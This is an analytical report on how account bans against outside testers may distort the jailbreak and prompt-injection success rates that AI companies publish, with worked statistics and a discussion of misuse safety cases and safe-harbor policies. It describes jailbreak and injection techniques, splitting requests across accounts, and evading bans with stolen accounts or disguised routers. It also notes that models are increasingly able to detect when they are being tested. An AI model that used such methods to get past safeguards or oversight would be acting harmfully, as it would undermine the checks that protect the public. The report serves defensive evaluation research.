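# Does account enforcement against testers make AI models look safer than they are?

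## How jailbreak and injection rates are reported, and where account bans come in

Companies that sell access to AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish figures on how often attackers get past these refusals, and for recent models the figures are mostly low. Both companies also monitor their customers' accounts for misuse. If an account breaks the usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses, they may warn its owner or restrict, suspend or close the account. All of this is called account enforcement.

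Account enforcement can also affect researchers. An external tester, meaning someone outside the company who probes a model for failures with or without its permission, types much the same words as a person with bad intentions, so monitoring software has little basis for telling them apart. A low jailbreak or injection rate therefore has two possible explanations, and both can be true at once. The model may resist attack, or the people who would have found the failures may have lost their accounts, avoided risky tests for fear of losing them, or found something and kept quiet. Closing accounts may also stop real attackers and so protect the public. How much each explanation accounts for depends largely on which rate is reported and how it was measured.

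### What counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a short overview from the US Congress's audit office, describes three common techniques. In role-play, the user asks the model to act as a character that has no restrictions. In a "crescendo", the user starts with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden one in small steps. In automated attacks, AI models keep rewriting a refused request until a version gets through. According to the overview, no current generative system is immune.

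Most jailbreaks work on only one question or a few. A universal jailbreak works on most or all questions in a forbidden area. Companies worry about this kind most, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each step of a plan. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its flagship model in September, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

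Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. (OpenAI also speaks of "direct" injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but that is closer to a jailbreak.) A person who plants text on a web page needs no account with the AI company, so there may be no account to ban, whereas a researcher who tests the same attack usually does need one.

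The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, or by the number of tasks attempted. It therefore depends on what counts as a success. For example, evaluators have to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded if the model gives bomb-making advice that is vague, wrong or already widely available. In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure is rated "informational", however well it gets around the model's refusal.

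Researchers and developers have already disagreed in public about what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher published what he presented as a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere, SecurityWeek reported. Whoever was right, the researcher would count a jailbreak that Anthropic would not.

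### One test, three rates

Suppose a tester writes ten forbidden tasks and tries each one fifteen times, for 150 attempts in all. Six attempts succeed, on three of the ten tasks: three on one, two on another and one on the third.

| What is counted | Successes | Out of | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6 | 150 | 4% |
| Tasks, with fifteen attempts at each | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Persistent attackers who try everything and need one success | 1 | 1 | 100% |

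All three rates are correct. The first row shows how often a model misbehaves under attack, and the rows below it show whether a persistent criminal gets what he wants.

A reader also can't convert one rate into another without more information. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 4% and *n* at 15, that is about 46%, yet the tester in the example broke only 30% of the tasks, because the successes were concentrated on the weak ones. The formula does show why bans matter. If a ban stops the attacker after five attempts, the 46% falls to about 18%, even though the model hasn't changed.

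OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives both per-query and multi-attempt results. In the company's own automated tests of hidden-instruction attacks, the model resisted 99.79% of the time, averaged per query, up from 96.23%. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time. The red-teaming firm Gray Swan, which attacks systems to find their faults, ran a benchmark of 1,810 selected injection attacks on the same model. It estimated that attackers succeed 8.5% of the time within fifteen attempts, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Either 0.21% or 8.5% could honestly be quoted as the headline figure. The number of attempts explains only part of the gap, because fifteen attempts at 0.21% each would give a success rate of at most about 3%. The rest must come from differences in the attacks and scenarios tested.

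For jailbreaks spread over a conversation, OpenAI uses a stricter rule: the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Companies have no common way of reporting results. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared how three of them reported prompt injection. Anthropic gave success rates for four separate settings in which its models act as agents. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts. Google said Gemini 3 improved on earlier models but gave no absolute rates. OpenAI has since started to show results for one, ten and fifteen attempts, so the comparison is partly out of date, but two companies' percentages still can't be compared without checking what each one measures.

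### The model and the system around it

Customers never use the model by itself. Several layers sit between a customer's request and the answer, and a published jailbreak or injection rate may cover one or most of them.

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse. A company can also add standing instructions, called the "system prompt", which the model processes before the user's first message. Filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, then check inputs and outputs. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that only detects whether a conversation touches the topic, then a slower one that reasons about the content and blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop the answer partway through. The outermost layer is account monitoring, which tracks what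 a customer does over time.

OpenAI ran the main jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model alone, with the production filters off, and describes them as a measure of one layer of defense. The results therefore reflect the model's training but not the effect of the filters. Gray Swan's injection test used a version with safeguards on.

Tests of the successor model before its November release show how much this matters. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, an early version with the outer biological filters off rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. A tester could therefore have reported near-total failure or a perfect score for the same underlying model in the same weeks. (SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version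 that refused every request on that task even without the filters.) The system prompt has a smaller effect. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than over the API (the interface for programmers) with no system prompt.

None of these tests, as their makers describe them, includes account enforcement. An attack success rate records whether attempts got through, but not whether the company would have closed the account on, say, the fourth attempt. That is appropriate for measuring the model's own resistance to attack, but it means the rates leave out any protection that bans provide and anything that bans conceal.

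### Company tests, commissioned tests and published failures

People who call jailbreak rates "low" may mean any of three things, and bans bear on each differently.

A reported jailbreak or injection rate may come from the company's own tests, the kind published in system cards. Staff or automated attackers run these tests with the company's own access, so there is no customer account to close. In one measured portion of the work, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the attacked model. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with writing exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. Much of the company's red-teaming could also draw on the model's private reasoning and the text of the safeguard policies, which no outsider sees. Bans on outsiders cannot directly lower a rate produced this way. Company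 tests can also reveal weaknesses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in places and that it had adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests in response. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly.

Company tests also have weaknesses. The company picks the attacks and decides what counts as success. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models have become better at noticing when they are being tested. Bans could also affect company figures indirectly. Part of OpenAI's testing replays jailbreaks already known from earlier periods. If bans stop outsiders from finding and reporting new ones, that collection may grow more slowly, and a model can score well against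 outdated attacks.

Others mean the results of outside testing that a company arranges or invites. Commissioned testers work under an agreement. For GPT-6 Astra, four private firms looked for jailbreaks through a special testing interface that showed at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they found none that met the severity criteria. This category also includes public attack competitions and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting failures within a stated scope. Anthropic's programme for reporting suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on the platform HackerOne loosely fits here too. Whether bans can affect these results depends on the terms. An exempt account, which the company has agreed not to suspend for testing, removes most of the concern, but an invitation to report jailbreaks does not necessarily include permission to look for them.

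Outsiders also publish failures independently, in papers, blog posts and social media threads. The number of published failures is a count, though people often treat it as a rate. A rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many testers tried, how many hours they spent, or how many gave up. If one model has ten published jailbreaks and another has two, the second may be five times as resistant, or a fifth as many people may have been willing to test it. Bans can directly lower the count by stopping testers partway through their work or deterring others from starting.

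A single published failure can still have large effects, so it matters who is able to look for jailbreaks. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models and cited an alleged jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Anthropic then suspended the models for everyone and has since brought back Fable 5.

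Bans also make published rates harder to check. An independent group that doubted the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and wanted to repeat the test would have to run 1,810 attacks, many of them more than once, that try to make the model steal data, destroy files and move money. From an ordinary account, which the company monitors and can suspend like any other customer's, these would look like real attempts at crime. The published figure may be accurate, but if outsiders can't reproduce it without the company's consent, readers have to take it on trust.

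### From a flag to a closed account

Enforcement usually starts with software. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic says it learns of violations through its own detection systems and reports from users. At OpenAI, accounts that pass set risk thresholds for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity may go on to a deeper automated review, and in certain cases a person looks at them. A pattern of requests is more likely to lead to this kind of review than one odd question. OpenAI lists repeated attempts to chain exploits together and to get practical help with biological work that crosses its policy line, but a good test also requires persistence.

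OpenAI's response depends on the product and the severity. It may watch the account more closely, or invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, where vetted specialists get fuller help. It may also cut off the most advanced biology or cyber abilities, or move the account to stricter blocking. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as high-risk than from others.

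That last measure complicates any test from an ordinary account. A tester whom the company has flagged but not banned may be attacking a more cautious version of the model than a new user would get, perhaps without knowing it. Later attempts will fail more often, and the tester may conclude that the model is robust, even though those attempts measured how it responds to people the company already suspects.

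When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a digest of an OpenAI post. Developers who use OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one offender without affecting the product's other users. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work.

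The last step is an appeal. At Anthropic, the banned user logs in and fills out a form, and the safeguards team looks into the case.

### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 on its Transparency Hub. It reported far smaller numbers in earlier editions of the page, which cover late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025 (Anthropic).

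| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the latest half-year. Appeals rose roughly in proportion, at between three and four for every hundred bans, but more of them succeeded. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on appeal in late 2025, about 3% of the appeals in that period, and 42,000 in early 2026, about 11%. Broader enforcement may have caught more innocent people, or reviewers may have become more lenient, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

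These figures cannot show how many testers lost accounts, because Anthropic does not break them down by reason. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of the usage policy, for signing up from a country it does not serve, or for another breach of its terms. In August 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but the next edition added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The wider wording cannot by itself explain the jump in 2026, since the 1.45 million figure was already reported under it, but it does make the older figures an unreliable baseline.

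The totals count accounts, and one spammer may hold thousands. They leave out people who stopped after getting a warning or being moved to a stricter model, and people who never ran a test for fear of a ban. If one in ten thousand banned accounts belonged to a tester, testers lost 1,140 accounts in six months, nearly three times the number of external testers (a little over 400) that OpenAI described for the original GPT-5. If it was one in a million, they lost eleven, and the published numbers give no reason to prefer either guess.

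The ban total won't show whether enforcement makes models look safer than they are, but a controlled comparison might. Testers of equal skill would attempt a fixed list of forbidden tasks on one model with one set of filters, some using exempt accounts and others ordinary ones, and every attempt would be recorded. The study would measure how much higher the attack success rate is from exempt accounts, per attempt and per task, and how many of the failures testers find they report. If the two groups do equally well per attempt but the ordinary accounts get through far fewer attempts before the company steps in, enforcement is reducing the number of failures found, while the model's resistance is the same for both. Whether that counts as hidden weakness or real protection depends on whether a determined criminal, who can buy a stolen account, gets more attempts than a researcher who obeys the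 ban.

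## A model of how bans could hide failures, and of when they are real protection

How many failures outsiders report depends partly on the AI model and partly on how hard people look. Multiplying four numbers keeps those two things apart:

*expected reports = testers × attempts per tester × chance of success per attempt × share of successes reported*

The chance of success per attempt depends on the AI model and its filters. Account enforcement can reduce the number of testers, the length of their search and their willingness to report, even if the company changes nothing about the model.

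Suppose an attack on a model succeeds 0.2% of the time. If the company rarely suspends anyone, 20 outside testers make 100 attempts each and report 90% of their successes. If suspensions are common, only four testers remain, and they stop after 50 attempts each and report half of their successes.

| | Light enforcement | Heavy enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 20 | 4 |
| Attempts per tester | 100 | 50 |
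| Chance of success per attempt | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes | 4 | 0.4 |
| Share of successes reported | 90% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one success | 98% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one report | 97% | 18% |

Reports fall 18-fold under heavy enforcement. Fewer testers account for a factor of 5, shorter searches for a factor of 2, and testers not reporting the failures they find for a factor of 1.8. An onlooker would most likely see no reports and might well conclude that the company had fixed the model. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from a controlled comparison.

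The attack success rate is the same in both columns, though an estimate from the four remaining testers' 200 attempts would be much less precise. Bans distort a properly calculated rate only if they do more than reduce the number of attempts.

### Fewer testers, shorter searches, milder topics and silence

Losing a tester probably reduces the number of failures found by more than losing the same number of attempts. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bug bounties on HackerOne and found that the number of bugs grew with the number of researchers enrolled, raised to the power 1.10. At that rate, going from 20 researchers to 4 cuts the number of bugs found nearly sixfold, slightly more than the fivefold cut in researchers. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any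 one programme, and the chance of finding another dropped quickly. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that researchers exhaust what their own skills and mindset can find, so a newcomer finds bugs that a veteran would miss however long he stayed. This evidence is limited because well-known companies attract more researchers and may also have more software to break, and because a jailbreak isn't a software bug.

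A similar pattern appears in prompt injection. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) identified five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes of wording. One person contributed every attack in the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each contributed every attack in one of the other families. If those four had not taken part, someone else might have found the same attacks, but the competition might also have missed the most general weaknesses it recorded.

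Enforcement can remove testers without closing any accounts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers attacks only on models for which its team had a licence or institutional authorisation. The team accepted a narrower set of models as a result, and so contributed no testers for the models it left out. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, prohibits red-teaming without prior approval in its *Red Teaming* policy. The possible penalties include a ban from the whole platform, so a tester risks losing access to every model there at once.

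Bans also cut short a tester's search for failures. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model by training another on its answers, treats an attacker's queries as a budget. Money limits that budget, and so do the provider's rate limits, monitoring and terms-of-service enforcement, except to the extent that the attacker can evade the provider's controls. A tester has the same kind of budget but usually can't evade those controls.

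How much a shorter search loses depends on when the finds come. In the contest that *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes, 39 of the 217 active participants solved their first challenge within an hour, and 68 needed more than a day. If the organisers had closed every account after 24 hours, nearly a third of the players would have left no successes behind. (These appear to be hours on the clock, sleep included, so they overstate the work.)

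Fear can change what people test as well as how long they test it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) draw on their own and their colleagues' experience of testing AI systems. They describe an incentive to pick less important risks, for example by studying fairly benign prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones. This can lower the overall attack success rate. Suppose 1% of attempts on weapons questions succeed, and 0.1% of attempts to make the model write insults. A thousand attempts on each yield 11 successes in 2,000, or 0.55%. If nervous testers move 900 of their weapons attempts over to insults, the 2,000 attempts yield about three successes, or 0.15%. The model looks nearly four times as safe, although the number of attempts is the same and every figure is accurate. Reporting each topic separately would fix this, and would also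 show that the weapons figure rested on only 100 attempts.

Some testers find a failure and keep it to themselves. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers who are unsure of the rules may share a finding only with close contacts, or disclose it late. A tester who tells the company but not the public still helps get the fault fixed, but the public record can then understate what the company has learned. If the tester tells nobody, the fault remains for the next person who finds it.

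It is hard to measure how many people never started testing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from researchers who chose to do safety work, and leaves out those who decided against it, had no access or feared legal liability. Any survey of active testers will miss the same people.

### What a record with no failures can rule out

Heavy enforcement often leaves a record with no successful attacks. Such a record puts an upper limit on the success rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

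If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so after *n* attempts without a success, statisticians give 0 to 3/*n* as the 95% confidence interval for the rate.

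With 2,000 attempts the limit is 0.15%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. The invented model above had a true rate of 0.2%, so 2,000 attempts without a success would have been good evidence that the rate was lower than that. With 200 attempts, testers would get no successes 67% of the time, and they couldn't then distinguish this model from a perfect one or from one with a rate seven times as high.

Unreported successes raise the limit further. If testers report only half their successes, no reports from 200 attempts means that the rate of *reported* success is probably below 1.5%, and the real rate could be 3%. If nobody knows how many attempts people made, as is usually the case with jailbreaks published online, we can't calculate a limit. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so the limit it gives is too low if someone sends 500 rewordings of one idea and each is counted as a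 separate attempt.

Records with only a few failures have a similar problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five. Because some versions were tested more than others, the team reported vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

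| Filter version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier that checks answers in context | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The production version looks 13 times as strong as the last generation by raw counts (one vulnerability against 13), but less than four times as strong per query. Even the per-query difference is uncertain, because at the last generation's rate 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (again treating queries as independent). The improvement may well be real, but the raw counts are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

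The two-stage version also shows how a finding of no universal jailbreaks can depend on who did the testing. Testers in the bounty programme found no single jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in nearly the detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though doing so took a lot of effort and automated tools.

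### When the success rate changes with effort

In the Gray Swan competition, success per attempt didn't fall as testing went on. Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts and got roughly straight lines for every model. They also found no clear relation between the number of people who attacked a model and its attack success rate per attempt, which ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a setting like that, banning half the testers at random would halve the number of failures and leave the rate about where it was, so a low rate from a big competition isn't suspect merely because more people could have taken part. If testers instead used up the easy attacks, the rate would fall over time, and cutting tests short would make a model look worse.

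For several models, the lines steepened somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and reused it. A competition that stopped at 3,000 attempts per model would not have shown this change.

Bans lower the success rate per attempt when an attack needs persistence. If an attack takes 60 attempts to work out and then succeeds one time in ten, a tester who makes 100 attempts can expect four successes, a rate of 4%. If the company closes each account after 50 attempts, the rate is zero, however many testers repeat the exercise. Searches this long do happen. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions past the last-generation filters, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The testers estimated that these jailbreaks took 27 hours each on average. The only jailbreak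 to do the same against the single classifier took 100 hours.

Bans can lower the measured success rate per task even if testers learn nothing from earlier attempts, because fewer tries at each task mean fewer chances to break it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines an earlier finding about repeated jailbreak attempts: the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks as a power of the number of attempts per prompt. If, for illustration, −ln(rate) equals 3 divided by the square root of the number of attempts, one attempt per prompt succeeds on 5% of the prompts, four attempts succeed on 22% and a hundred succeed on 74%. A company that stops testers after four attempts per prompt, instead of a hundred, would therefore lower the measured rate from 74% to 22% without changing the model.

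Enforcement can also raise the measured failure rate. Suppose that, of the original 20 testers, 16 are beginners who succeed in 0.1% of attempts and four are experts who succeed in 0.6%, for an average of 0.2%. If bans scare off only the beginners, the experts' 400 attempts yield 2.4 successes on average, compared with 4 for the full group. Outsiders find fewer failures, but the measured rate triples. If only the experts leave, the rate halves.

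It isn't obvious whether expert or less experienced testers would leave first. Experts may be better at keeping an account open, but people who test for a living often need the same accounts for other research and so have more to lose. Invited programmes tend to recruit experienced testers. Most of the 405 people Anthropic invited for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier study of its filters, had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters, though not everyone invited took part. Anyone who compares a rate from such a group with one from ordinary accounts is therefore comparing skill as well as enforcement.

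### When a ban is protection

The opposing argument is that enforcement protects the public. Attackers also need accounts and attempts, and closing accounts leaves them with fewer of both. A ban after a few attempts leaves the model as weak as it was, but criminals get far less out of the model, which is what the public cares about. On this view, a weakness that takes 500 attempts to reach matters little on a service that allows five, and a tester who finds it from an exempt account has measured something that real customers will almost never encounter.

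A ban seems to be real protection as long as it hinders attackers at least as much as testers, comes before the model gives the harmful answer, and is hard to get around.

Longpre and colleagues fear that companies discourage good-faith researchers from investigating flaws that malicious users exploit anyway. A university researcher works under her own name, and if she opens a second account after a ban, she may break the company's terms again and jeopardize her paper. A criminal doesn't have these worries. But a tester needs only one success to have something to report, whereas someone who spends months trying to build a weapon needs many useful answers and has to get past enforcement for all of them. For a long project, bans may well hinder the attacker more than the tester.

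Bans could have some effect even against prompt injection, where the case for them looks weakest because the attacker may need no account. Attackers still need somewhere to practise. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model that anyone can download, and reran them on Claude Opus 4.5, where none of them worked. An attacker who wants to hijack Claude therefore probably can't practise only on a downloadable model, and practising on Claude takes an account.

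The timing of a ban matters because if one reply contains everything the attacker wanted, closing the account the next morning only prevents further replies. A filter that blocks the reply itself protects better. Covert tests from ordinary accounts offer some evidence of how quickly suspensions happen in practice.

Filters also have a gap, though. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can split a dangerous job into small questions that each look harmless but whose answers together help with the job. To catch this, a company has to connect requests over time, and the obvious way to do that is by account. So account enforcement can provide protection that tests of single prompts would miss.

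Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could respond to bans by spreading the questions over many accounts, but they expect identity or payment checks to make this harder, and they note that account-level enforcement has worked in practice. How well bans protect depends heavily on how hard it is to get a new account. If a company closes each account after five attempts, an attacker whose method works 0.2% of the time will need about 100 accounts, on average, to succeed once. If each account takes a dollar and a minute to open, that comes to about $100 and less than two hours, but if each one requires a new verified identity, most people will give up.

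Well-funded attackers have more ways around account bans than researchers do. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sent queries through disguised third-party routers to avoid detection, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* Longpre and colleagues report that blanket bans on credit cards and e-mail addresses make it hard for a suspended researcher to start again, and that suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars. The same measures probably don't stop someone with a stolen card.

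### Pricing a ban in a misuse safety case

Some safety researchers have tried to quantify this with a misuse safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows the idea from Britain's Ministry of Defence and describes two ways to make the argument for AI. A developer can show that the model lacks the ability to give dangerous help. If the model has that ability, the developer has to show that safeguards, which can include bans, prevent its misuse.

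*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety argument based on an imaginary developer's safeguards. The example concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained its assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and checks customers' identities. It suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, then bans them if the requests continue. It also pays for reported jailbreaks and patches known ones every 24 hours.

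The developer measures its safeguards by how long they take to evade. Red team members try to fulfil a set of harmful requests written by experts. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent on evasion.

Clymer and colleagues don't use real bans in this main test because, they argue, red-teamers who constantly lost their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more volatile. This is the "attempts cut short" problem inside a company's own evaluation. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, a red-teamer who fulfils ten requests in 12 hours and incurs two notional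 bans, each adding 20 hours, gets a score of 52 hours.

With this design, the developer learns how weak the rest of the system is and can still count the ban's effect in slowing attackers down. The UK's AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper, also gives a practical reason for it. According to its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing all the safeguards at once is often difficult, so a developer can test them separately and combine the results.

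An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. Let *m* be the expected number of misuse attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from each one that succeeds. Let *f*(*t*) describe how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *S*(*t*) the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Then

*yearly risk = m × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt*

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the extra harm that the assistant adds. Safeguards enter through *S*. If a novice makes *Q* harmful requests a day on an unprotected assistant, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, so

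*S_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = S_unprotected(r/Q)*

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the protection from bans depends on the time it takes to replace an account. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers, which takes 20 days at five a day, and then has a 10% chance of causing the harm. If 50 novices a year would put in 20 days, the assistant without safeguards leads to five expected successes a year. Now suppose safeguards add 40 days, with 16 spent finding jailbreaks and 24 spent replacing eight banned accounts at three days each. If only five novices would persist for 60 days, expected successes fall to 0.5. But if buying a replacement account takes an hour, replacing all eight takes one working day and the whole project takes 37 days. If 15 novices would persist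 that long, expected successes are 1.5, three times as many, even though the model and the number of bans are the same.

The safety case therefore includes an explicit claim that the developer has estimated conservatively how much time bans add for attackers. The claim rests on a competent, well-motivated red team's tests of the identity checks and on expert judgement about illegal methods. The expert judgement looks like the weaker evidence. If experts overestimate how hard it is to get a stolen account, the developer will underestimate the risk, and the red team can't correct them because it isn't allowed to try to get one.

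Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and concede that some are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But in their scenario the company reports the worst cases to the police, and some people would presumably give up out of fear long before they ran out of time. The uplift model doesn't count this deterrence as a benefit of bans.

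They also assume that attempts are independent, although one person can publish a universal jailbreak that everyone else can use. To address this, they have the developer keep testing after release and fix dangerous weaknesses within a month. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. But the developer has to learn about the jailbreak first. In the example, it relies on a red team, which can include bounty hunters, to watch social media and black markets for new methods. If enforcement has stopped outsiders from looking for jailbreaks or publishing them, the developer may find out late. A company could then give its bans full credit for slowing attackers even though they also slowed its own response.

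Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that too many cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms. The method also suits slow harms much better than fast ones. They think such a safety case is hard to justify where an attacker can do significant damage with a small number of requests. The delay from a ban then gives little protection, because the attacker may already have the answer when the account closes.

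## What usage policies forbid, and the safe harbors proposed and adopted

An outsider who wants to check a published jailbreak rate usually has to break the AI company's rules to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards without permission, and both can close the account of anyone who tries. In 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers who follow stated rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it agrees not to suspend their accounts, or to restore them on appeal. Companies have taken some steps toward a legal safe harbor, but they mostly limit the technical one to testers they have chosen.

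### Who may attack a model

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The first ban covers most jailbreaks, whatever the motive. OpenAI doesn't define the second, and its scope is unclear. It presumably covers a stranger who tries to get weapons advice out of ChatGPT. It might also cover a university group that runs a fixed list of harmful prompts and counts the refusals, although OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" in a passage about training rival models. A careful group would have to ask OpenAI for permission first, which it could refuse.

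OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, based on who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only that partner and that use. A tester could in principle get an exempt account this way, but OpenAI's only example is work for national security and law enforcement.

Individual ChatGPT users also accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid bypassing safety mitigations or extracting output automatically. A tester who writes a script to send ChatGPT 500 prompts would break the rule on automatic extraction even if every prompt were harmless. (Developers who use the API have separate business terms.) OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, that the law requires it to, or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. It refunds payments only where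 the law requires it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more explicit about permission. It bans bypassing the company's guardrails, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy exempts authorized security research from some of its other rules, including those on hacking. Users may have Claude look for holes in software that they own, that the owner has agreed to let them test, or that a bug bounty covers. The ban on jailbreaking Claude itself is in a different part of the policy and has no such exemption. By contrast, Anthropic's new ban on sustained, needless cruelty toward its models doesn't apply to research, Business Standard reported in October 2026.

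Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or close an account, on suspicion alone. This seems to be a lower standard than OpenAI's, though OpenAI also decides for itself whether a user has broken its rules. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean they broke the policy. But a banned tester who opens a second account commits another violation, as does a colleague who lends her an account.

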